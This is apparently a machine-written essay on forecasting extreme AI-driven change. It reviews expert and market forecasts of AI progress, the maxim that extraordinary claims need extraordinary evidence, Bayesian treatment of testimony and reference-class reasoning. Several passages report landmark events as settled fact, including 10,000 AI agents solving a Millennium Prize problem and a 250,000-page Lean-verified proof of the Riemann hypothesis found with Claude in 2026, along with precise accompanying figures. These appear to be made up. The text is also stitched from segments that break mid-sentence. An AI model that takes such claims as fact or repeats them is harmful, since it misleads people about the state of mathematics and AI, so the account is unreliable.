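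The panel's forecasts of 10% for 2027 and 20% for 2030 have not proved too low on the question as written, although they look clearly wrong. The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof when TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) appeared the next day, and the institute's rules don't allow recognition before late 2028. On Mayland's reading, the answer for 2027 will therefore be no, and the panel's 10% was too high. The answer for 2030 is still open.

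| | Mayland | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2027 | 2% | 10% |
| Score if the answer is no | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Probability by 2030 | 40% | 20% |
| Score if the answer is yes | −0.92 | −1.61 |
| Score if the answer is no | −0.51 | −0.22 |

We can't tell from these numbers what the experts believed about AI. An expert who gave 20% by 2030 might have thought AI had a 40% chance of finding a proof in time, and that the Clay Institute then had a 50% chance of recognising it by the deadline. Another might have given the same 20% because they thought a proof only 20% likely, but any proof certain to be recognised by then.

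The forecasters' written reasons are more informative. Many who gave low estimates mentioned the two-year rule, which is still a good reason. Others wrote that AI would need an entirely new design, or that it could not do creative mathematics at all. A proof came a year later, which is strong evidence against the view that such work was far off, though claims about the 2025 models may still have been correct.

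Other forecasts have similar complications. In late 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 38% chance of "yes" on the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). Another Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), had a median forecast of December 2035, but only 17 people had answered it, and it required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

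### The Riemann hypothesis

A cleaner test came ten weeks later, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is another of the Millennium problems and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to the mathematician Häggström (2026) in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. Nobody could read that much quickly, but Lean can check it, and the blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified the proof.

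Days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus for a solution by anyone was 2035. In July it had still been in the 2040s, so forecasters were moving in the right direction, but far too slowly. A month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Mowshowitz says many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, and he thinks their real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

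A median forecast of 2035 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with some chance of a proof in 2026. If the chance were the same every year, a median nine years away would imply about a 7% chance in the next 12 months and 0.8% in the next 40 days. Mowshowitz describes a much worse forecast by Claude, which put the chance at 0.05% for a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude's main error was to overlook that the question was itself evidence, since people are more likely to ask about an imminent proof when they have heard that one exists.

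The list of AI's successes may be as selective as a collection of mistaken sceptics, because AI may have solved only the famous problems that happen to suit it. This objection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Others suggested that the problem must have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, another researcher who fears advanced AI, granted this but answered that much more efficient methods for AI might then also be easier to find than expected. His argument is a reason to be more uncertain about AI research, but it does not show that such methods exist.

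The surprise also led people to overcorrect. Before the proof, a prediction market gave a 5% chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, the central open problem of theoretical computer science, before 2028. A week later, the chance was above 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. The market also gave a 16% chance of a verified solution within 37 days, which he considered too high.

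### What enthusiasts expected of 2025

The people in these examples mostly underestimated AI, so it helps to look at a group that expected rapid progress. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people who had made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

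| Measure | Value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
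| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

A forecast of no change would have done badly on nearly every measure. The enthusiasts' forecasts were close on research tasks and mathematics, though OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey. They overestimated both progress on software repairs and public concern. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

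Respondents underestimated revenue the most, and revenue measures an effect of AI, not only a capability. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, because the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. Better arithmetic about compounding would not have corrected this mistake, because the growth rate itself was too low.

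The panel's later forecasts were also too low on some tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, an OpenAI model scored 33%. A reader noted that the model had solved five of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The forecast was too low, but calling the result four years' progress in a few weeks would overstate it.

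The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that panellists had raised their expectations by spring 2026. They rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The changes were small, and 11% of participants lowered their rating by more than a point.

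The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. AI could then complete tasks of 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Yet the experts' median year for artificial general intelligence, assuming it comes this century, was 2050. In this survey, the term meant affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost all non-physical work. Someone can consistently expect both fast progress on software tasks and a long wait for artificial general intelligence if they think the remaining tasks are of a different kind.

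### When a vote share becomes a probability

One of the panel's best-known results came from a confusing question. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description as the best match at the end of that year. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will, even though the first thinks the panel's verdict will almost certainly not be "rapid". The institute asked about future opinions so that it could score answers even though there is no objective test of "rapid". In December 2025 it reworded its report to describe the result as a forecast of what panellists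 would say.

The critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. It included AI that could handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option. One of the report's authors, writing in a personal capacity, answered that respondents were asked only for the best match, so those who expected less could still choose "slow". This is a fair defence, but it means a vote for "slow" provides little information about how slow the respondent expects progress to be.

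### Large advances, ordinary growth

A forecaster can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right about the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists in 2025 and 2026, which used similar scenarios but did ask for probabilities, found that they expected large advances. They gave a 47% chance to the moderate scenario, in which AI completes programming tasks that take a person five days and helps run laboratories, and a 14% chance to rapid progress. Together, these give a 61% chance of at least moderate progress by 2030.

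Yet the economists' median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year, only a little higher than those of official and private forecasters, who typically expect about 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. If AI progressed rapidly, the economists expected growth of 3.5%, and experts as a whole expected around 4%. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy 25% larger in 2050. In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55%, with AI causing roughly half of the decline. The Forecasting Research Institute observes that these changes are large but have historical parallels.

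The economists may have anchored on the trend, starting from a familiar figure and adjusting it too little. Some of their reasons apply less well to the rapid scenario, in which robots can do nearly all household and industrial work. They cited an ageing population, which slows growth by reducing the number of workers, but these robots could do the missing workers' jobs. They also noted that no rich country has sustained double-digit growth, but this is weaker evidence about an economy with such robots than about one without them.

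The economists may instead have had good reason to expect bottlenecks. The institute told them that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating it could delay its use. American factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Approval can cause similar delays. If discovering a drug takes 3 years and testing and approval take 10, instant discovery shortens the process only from 13 years to 10. The panel's experts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up just 5% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2030, and many cited the time that approval takes. Mayland made a similar argument about self-driving taxis, because companies must deal with regulators city by city. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly.

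Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan defend a version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The forecasting record fits this distinction fairly well, because forecasters were most often too cautious about benchmarks and formal proofs, which have checkable answers. Häggström finds the same successes more worrying, because he thinks AI research has much in common with mathematics, so AI may soon be able to improve itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads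 to superintelligence.

The revenue figures are some evidence against slow adoption, since customers were paying for AI much sooner than even enthusiasts had expected. But $30.4 billion was equal to only about 0.1% of the US economy. Three more years of 4.8-fold growth would bring that to about 11%, which is very unlikely unless businesses reorganise much of their work around AI.

The survey cannot show whether the economists were anchoring, because someone who expects bottlenecks could also answer 3.5%. To help separate the two explanations, the institute could ask economists to assume that businesses throughout the economy were already using the rapid scenario's machines. Those whose forecasts had assumed slow adoption should then raise them sharply. Any who still answered 3.5% would need to name another bottleneck, such as energy or raw materials, and explain why the machines could not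 relieve it.

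## How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

Sceptics often answer a forecast of extreme change with the maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a message to a mailing list on American English, traces his wording to the Washington Post of 16 December 1977. Marcello Truzzi, a sociologist and magician, demanded "extraordinary proof" in 1975, and said he had adapted the idea from the philosopher David Hume and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Neither Sagan nor Truzzi said how much evidence is enough. That depends on how probable the claim was before the evidence came in, and on how easily the same evidence could have arisen if the claim were false.

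### Hume on miracles and frost

In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence." He argued that we trust witnesses only because we have usually found their reports to be true, and that we trust the laws of nature because experience has never contradicted them. If a witness says that a dead man came back to life, these two kinds of experience conflict, and Hume advises subtracting the weaker from the stronger. Uniform experience counts against a miracle, so testimony can establish one only if its being false would be "more miraculous" than the event.

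Hume applied similar reasoning to events that are merely strange. He described an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume wrote that he "reasoned justly", because nothing in his life resembled it. In a later note, Hume explained that people in Sumatra had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they could not be sure what would happen to it there. Frost was extraordinary to them but not miraculous, and fairly strong testimony should have convinced them. Most forecasts of extreme change are like the reports of frost, since they describe what will happen in conditions that nobody has experienced.

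Hume allowed that testimony could prove some violations of the usual course of nature. If authors in every language agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers found the same tradition everywhere, he thought philosophers should accept it. But if every historian of England said that Queen Elizabeth had died that day and returned to the throne a month later, he would suspect a trick. He said he treated the cases differently because many analogies suggest that nature can decay. Another good reason is that a royal court could fake a death far more easily than authors all over the world could invent the same darkness.

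### Price's newspaper and the lottery

Richard Price, the minister and mathematician who published Thomas Bayes's work on probability after Bayes's death, replied to Hume in the 1760s. Earman reprints the reply in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) and mostly sides with Price. Price pointed out that ordinary reports convince us of very improbable things all the time. Suppose a newspaper is right two times in three and prints nine unusual stories, such as the birth of triplets or a death by lightning. A reader who rejects all nine because each event is rarer than a newspaper mistake treats a source that is right six times in nine as if it were never right. A particular lottery result is even less likely than these events, yet nobody doubts it when they read it.

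Suppose a lottery has a million numbers and a newspaper prints the winning one correctly 99% of the time. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the 999,999 wrong numbers. If it reports that 482,917 won, the report is 99% likely to be right, even though that number had only a one in a million chance of winning. This is because the newspaper was also very unlikely to print 482,917 by mistake. The chance of that particular error is 1% divided by 999,999, or about one in 100 million, while the chance that 482,917 won and the newspaper printed it correctly is about 99 in 100 million.

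Now suppose a friend who bought one ticket says that he won. The prior is the same, but a friend who is joking, lying or misreading his ticket will nearly always claim a win. If one in 10,000 friends who lost would say they won, the claim is about 99% likely to be false.

| | Newspaper names a number | Friend says he won |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance of this report if it is true | 99% | 100% |
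| Chance of this report if it is false | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Likelihood ratio | 99 million | 10,000 |
| Probability after the report | 99% | 1% |

Price knew his argument had limits. He wrote that we would believe a report that number 1500 came first in a lottery but hesitate to believe the same report about number 1. The two results are equally likely, he wrote, but number 1 makes a better story. We should also distrust a man who reports that a certain number won when he knows of a bet on it.

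Laplace quantified this distrust in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). In his example, a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten says that number 79 was drawn from an urn containing a thousand numbers. If he has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the probability that he is right is 90%. If he has bet on 79 and would name it in one of every nine lies, the probability falls to 7.5%. Laplace then replaced the numbers with 999 black balls and one white ball. If the witness reports white, the probability that he is right is only 9 in 1,008, or 0.9%, because a liar who has seen a black ball has just one false colour to name.

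If a witness errs one time in ten and is equally likely to mistake either colour for the other, then when the witness says that a ball drawn at random from 99 white balls and one black one is black, the report is about 8% likely to be true. Price mistakenly thought it was 90% likely. Earman concludes that a low prior sometimes weakens testimony as Hume said and sometimes does not, depending on how the testimony could be false.

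A bare forecast that the world is about to change completely is more like the friend's claim than the newspaper's. People who are wrong about the future often make this forecast, since it attracts attention and is easy to state. A detailed forecast that has already partly come true is more like the newspaper's report. For example, a chemist who predicts the freezing point of an unfamiliar liquid is unlikely to be right by luck.

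### The maxim as Bayes' rule

In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. A prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 would make the claim as likely as not. Raising the probability to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, would take a ratio of 891.

| Prior | Ratio needed for even odds | Ratio needed for 90% | Independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, that reach even odds |
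|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 2 |
| 3% | 32 | 291 | 4 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 8,991 | 7 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 million | about 9 million | 13 |

The last column shows that no single piece of evidence has to be extraordinary. Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces are independent, so five modest ones are enough for a claim that began at 1%. In 1838 the mathematician Charles Babbage argued against Hume that enough independent witnesses could establish any miracle. Earman shows that the witnesses don't even have to be reliable in the ordinary sense. Suppose each would report the event 90% of the time if it happened and 60% if it did not. Each report has a ratio of only 1.5, but twelve independent reports have a combined ratio of about 130, which raises a 1% prior to 57%.

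The strength of several reports together depends on how independent they are. Suppose three newspapers report an event with a prior probability of 1%, and each would report it 90% of the time if it happened and 9% of the time if it did not. Each report is then 10 times as likely if the event happened as if it did not. If the newspapers investigate separately, these ratios multiply to 1,000, and the event is 91% likely. If two of them copy the first, the three reports count as one, and the event is 9% likely. The other two might instead copy only some of the time, each repeating the first newspaper's mistake half the time but still reporting a real event 90% of the time. Their reports then each have a ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the event is about 25% likely.

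If the friend with the lottery ticket believes he won because he read his number in the newspaper, his claim adds no evidence to the newspaper's report, even though the two seem to confirm each other. He would make the same claim whether or not the newspaper was right.

Earman refuses to believe in alien abductions for a similar reason, although a great many Americans say they have been abducted. They draw similar pictures of their captors, which he takes as a sign that they have seen the same television programmes. He would change his mind if somebody produced pieces of a flying saucer. Forecasters also read the same papers and learn from one another, so a hundred experts who agree may provide little more evidence than a few, whether they predict extreme change or hardly any.

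### What counts as extraordinary

The geologist Deming (2016) complains in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that people can use the maxim to dismiss almost anything if they never say what makes a claim extraordinary. Sagan left the word undefined, and Truzzi defined it as "unexpected", but people differ in what they expect. Deming gives the example of a group of geologists who proposed in 2007 that a comet or asteroid had caused a sudden cooling about 12,900 years ago, based on iridium and glass spherules they had found in sediments of that age. Critics called the idea an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence, which Deming considers a way of avoiding the evidence the geologists had found.

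Deming proposes, based on his reading of Hume, that a claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations contradict that exact claim. If people have seen lead fall a million times, it takes a million and one observations to establish that lead can hang in the air. The claim that a machine could fly was never extraordinary by this definition, because the stones people had seen falling had no engines or wings. Deming thinks that cold fusion, the supposed release of nuclear energy at room temperature, was not extraordinary because nobody had tried the same experiment before and failed.

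The demand for a definition is fair, and the flying machine example is a good warning against using records from one set of conditions to rule out an event in another. But counting observations does not measure the strength of evidence. One newspaper report can be enough to establish a result that had a one-in-a-million chance. Deming's rule also makes it too easy to accept new claims. On his count, the first apparently successful cold fusion experiment makes the evidence one to zero in its favour. Physicists had good reasons to doubt it anyway, because well-tested theory said that the nuclei would not fuse at a useful rate, and most surprising results from a single laboratory turn out to be mistakes. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2007) defends the maxim on the grounds that scientists already know a great deal and that some evidence is better than other evidence.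 Bayes' rule accounts for both, with existing knowledge in the prior and the quality of the evidence in the likelihood ratio.

A critic who calls a forecast extraordinary can therefore answer Deming by giving a prior and explaining where it comes from. The prior also should not depend on who benefits from the claim. The web page *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* warns that people are tempted to demand extraordinary evidence for everyday claims they would rather not believe.

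### When the argument itself may be wrong

Forecasts of extreme change usually come with an argument, and the probability at the end of an argument assumes that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to correct for this. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)**

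An expert's report gives only P(X | A), the probability of X if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the report puts the chance that an experiment will cause a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks excellent, so a reader thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a mistake in the report rather than extremely bad luck.

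Another argument might put the chance of an upheaval at 90%. If the argument fails, the listener's estimate returns to what it would be without the argument, say 3%. The table applies the formula to both arguments.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Catastrophe, after a report of 1 in a billion | Upheaval, after an argument for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 in a million | 90% |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 89% |
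| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 81% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 47% |
| 20% | 1 in 1,250 | 20% |

A small doubt about the report of safety changes the estimated risk enormously, but the same doubt barely affects the argument for upheaval. Only a large doubt would lower the probability of upheaval from 90% to 20%, but large doubts are often reasonable when an argument is about the future of civilisation.

Ord and colleagues suggest dividing the doubt into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Ord and colleagues infer from studies of hospital drug charts that staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb knew the relevant physics, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7.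 The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The physicist Lord Kelvin estimated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. William Preece's proof that electric light could not be subdivided used a sound theory and correct calculations, but its model assumed the wrong lamps.

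The probabilities of the three parts multiply. If a listener thinks the theory behind a forecast of upheaval is 70% likely to be adequate, the model 60% likely given the theory, and the calculations 95% likely to be right, the argument has a 40% chance of being sound. If the other figures stay the same, the upheaval is then 38% likely.

The listener's probabilities also have to be consistent. Someone who gives an upheaval a 3% chance, and accepts that certain premises would make it 90% likely, can give those premises together at most a 3.3% chance, because 0.9 × 3.3% is already 3%. If they examine the premises and find each one plausible, they have to raise the 3% or find the premise they believe too readily. An argument can change someone's mind this way without any new observation. It can also make the upheaval seem less likely, by showing that a premise is less plausible than it looked.

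Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which some people feared would create black holes or a form of matter that would consume the earth. A safety analysis for a collider on Long Island put the chance of the second disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. It did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the earth having survived natural collisions, and observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare survival is. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

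Ord and colleagues asked how unlikely a disaster at the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, would have to be to keep expected deaths below 1,000. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and that the safety report should not settle the question.

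This last figure, P(X | not-A), largely decides the result, and it is the hardest to estimate. A mistake in a safety report does not make a machine dangerous, and many mistakes would leave the danger as small as before. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a million even if the report is flawed will find the risk acceptable, but they have to defend that figure without relying on the report. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at CERN. A number that small has no practical meaning, because the chance of having overlooked something is far larger.

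Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings is more persuasive than that number. They argue that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that survived would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that if any survived and lost their charge, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers the case where the previous one fails. If three arguments were independent and each had a 1% chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a million, though a mistake in shared physics could defeat more than one of them.

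Ord and colleagues argue that this correction does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They say there is no known way for a pencil to do this, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel. They also apply the correction to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion was right, the combined estimate would still be about one in 10 million.

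### Evidence about an event without precedent

No one has watched a civilisation go through the changes these forecasts describe, so the evidence has to be indirect. The most common kind is a trend, which supports a forecast only to the extent that rival forecasts predicted something else. Both sides in the dispute over explosive growth now expect AI's test scores to keep rising, so AI companies' revenue is a more useful trend to watch.

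Extrapolating a trend also won't reveal a threshold. Hume noted that cooling water passes "in a moment" from liquid to solid, without gradually stiffening first. The Indian prince could have cooled water from 30°C to 5°C and seen nothing to suggest ice. Knowing how water freezes would have helped him more. Understanding a mechanism lets us see that an event is possible and what it requires, so a mechanism can also be evidence against a forecast. If an economy needs some material that can't be produced faster, growth will stop at the limit of that supply, whatever the trend.

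Small-scale tests are often possible even when the full event has never happened. The prince could have asked for one, because ice-makers in northern India froze water in shallow pans on cold nights. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a theory of large disasters against the record of smaller ones of the same kind, since a theory that gets the small ones wrong should not be trusted on the large ones. For explosive growth, the equivalent would be a factory or an industry in which machines already do nearly all the work, including building more machines. If output there grew no faster than elsewhere, that would be good evidence against the forecast. Faster growth would be less conclusive, because a single industry can buy scarce materials from the rest of the economy, but the whole world cannot. The full-scale event may also involve processes that nobody saw in earlier tests, as Castle Bravo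 did.

When these run out, people turn to expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up shortly after its launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against launching in cold weather, though they had no large trials from which to calculate a precise probability. The paper argues that decisions about risk often have to rely on experts' rough and disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is right, but it does not make the estimates more accurate. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament never agreed on whether the chance of extinction was nearer 6% or 1%. A listener who cannot tell which group is right can still take any precaution that would be justified at 1%, because it would also be justified at 6%.

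Experts can make their judgements more reliable by having others check and challenge them. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and using separate models to estimate the same risk. They also suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that each then criticise the other's work. For a forecast of upheaval, the second team would instead look for reasons why nothing dramatic will happen.

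### When to decline a clever argument

Most people who hear an argument for extreme change cannot check it, and they may be right not to accept it. Scott Alexander defends them in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and claimed that Venus had once been a comet. The book seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped changing his mind only after reading other cranks, whose theories were as convincing as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

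Alexander points out that this is what Bayes' rule recommends. If false arguments in some field convince a person as often as true ones, then being convinced is no evidence, and they should keep their prior. Suppose a layman finds 95% of true arguments convincing and 90% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so a convincing argument should raise a probability of 3% only to 3.2%. If the same argument convinces a specialist, who finds 95% of true arguments convincing but only 10% of false ones, it should raise the specialist's probability from 3% to 23%.

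The policy is most reasonable in a field where the listener knows little, false arguments are common and polished, and acting on a bad one could do serious harm. Alexander limits it to such fields and trusts his own reasoning in most others. He gives the example of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed them. They will adopt some good treatments late, but they avoid acting on the many studies that are wrong. Anyone who wants to know how far to trust their own judgement can repeat Alexander's experiment by reading the best cases for several incompatible futures, including one in which little changes. If all of them seem nearly proven, the reader's judgement is a poor guide to which arguments on the subject are true.

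Alexander goes too far in saying that when someone presses an argument about ancient history on him, he will refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that it is right. Someone who keeps a prior of 3% still believes the claim has a 3% chance of being true, and a 3% chance of an upheaval can justify some preparation. The policy of keeping one's prior also has to apply to reassuring arguments, because a person who cannot judge the case that AI will transform the economy probably cannot judge an equally clever argument that it never will.

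Deferring to specialists is harder when they disagree, as they do about AI, or when they have not looked into the question. Alexander concedes that if everyone refused to follow strange arguments, nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong. He is glad that a few people do follow such arguments, even though those people are also the most likely to become cranks or terrorists.

A listener who cannot follow the steps of an argument can still test it by asking its author what should happen in the next year if it is sound. Suppose the author names an event that is 80% likely if the argument is sound, and an informed critic agrees that it is only 20% likely otherwise. If the event happens, the odds that the argument is sound rise fourfold.

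## Which past to compare with, and who bears the burden of proof

Two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence about AI and still disagree because they base their priors on different periods. One may use a century of steady growth, and the other ten thousand years in which growth sped up. This choice often decides the argument before either person looks at the evidence.

### Forecasting from similar cases

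*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Daniel Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo, describes Kahneman's time on a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. Each member estimated how much longer the work would take, and every answer fell between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curricula how similar teams had fared. The expert, who had just given an estimate in the same range as everyone else's, recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took about eight years to finish the curriculum.

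Kahneman and Lovallo called the team's method the inside view, because it started from the plan and the progress so far. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and looking at what happened in similar cases. This tends to work better for projects because a planner can't list everything that might go wrong, while the record of past projects reflects whatever went wrong in them. In Bayesian terms, the reference class supplies the prior, and the details of the case are evidence for adjusting it.

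The curriculum had an obvious reference class, but a forecast that AI will transform the economy belongs to several. It is a bold prediction about technology, and somewhere between a few per cent and half of those come true. It concerns a technology with many uses, like electricity, and no such technology has visibly raised the long-run growth rate of the richest economies since 1900. It is also a forecast that AI will remove a limit on growth. Farming and industry each did that, and growth became many times faster after both. Someone who is free to choose among these classes can get almost any prior.

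Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about such a choice in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. Hanson compared advanced AI with the arrival of farming and industry. On that comparison, AI could make the economy grow far faster, but the gains would spread widely and no single project would leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought that one AI might improve its own design, become better at improving it, and quickly overtake the rest of the world. He accepted the outside view for problems where the same causes operate each time, such as estimating when students will finish an essay. But farmers and factory owners had the same kind of brain as hunters, so he thought the growth rates of their economies were weak evidence about a machine that could redesign its own mind.

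Yudkowsky's condition is right, since a base rate is useful only while the causes behind it still operate, but his own account may still be inaccurate. Hanson answered that people should test a new theory on familiar cases before they trust it on an unprecedented one, and Yudkowsky's theory had undergone few such tests. Yudkowsky later gave the name "reference class tennis" to disputes in which each side keeps returning to its favourite comparison.

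In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the term "outside view". Someone had told him that because nobody had ever seen an AI take off, people could study the subject only with the outside view. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view works best when there are many past cases. He found that people now also used the term for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several opinions, and distrusting whatever sounds weird. Studies showing that reference classes improve forecasts don't support these other methods. He proposed that people name the method they are using instead. "On the outside view, this won't happen" might mean that such things have rarely happened, that most experts doubt it, or that it sounds absurd, and each of these needs a different answer.

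### A century and a half, or ten thousand years

Income per person in frontier economies, those with the highest incomes and best technology, has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and no lasting trend has exceeded about 3%. Extending that record to 2100 makes explosive growth look almost impossible.

Davidson also considers a longer record. In the data he uses, world output first grew by more than 0.3% a year around 1400, having first passed 0.03% around 5000 BC, and it passed 3% shortly after 1900. To someone living in 1400, 3% growth was therefore as far outside experience as 30% is today. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, so extending this record suggests that growth will reach 30% within decades. The economist David Roodman fitted a curve to the data, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043.

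Roodman's curve belongs to the same family as von Foerster's population formula and has the same fault that made that formula fail. According to Davidson, such curves typically imply that world output should already be growing by about 7% a year. When he adjusted the method to start from the actual growth rate, it predicted explosive growth about 40 years later than before. Davidson would rely more on the recent record for the near future, because its data are better, and more on the long record for distant dates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear which of the two records is the better guide.

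### How the unit changes the answer

We can also use the long record to count how often growth has jumped. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted several models to estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred model has three growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly constant interval.

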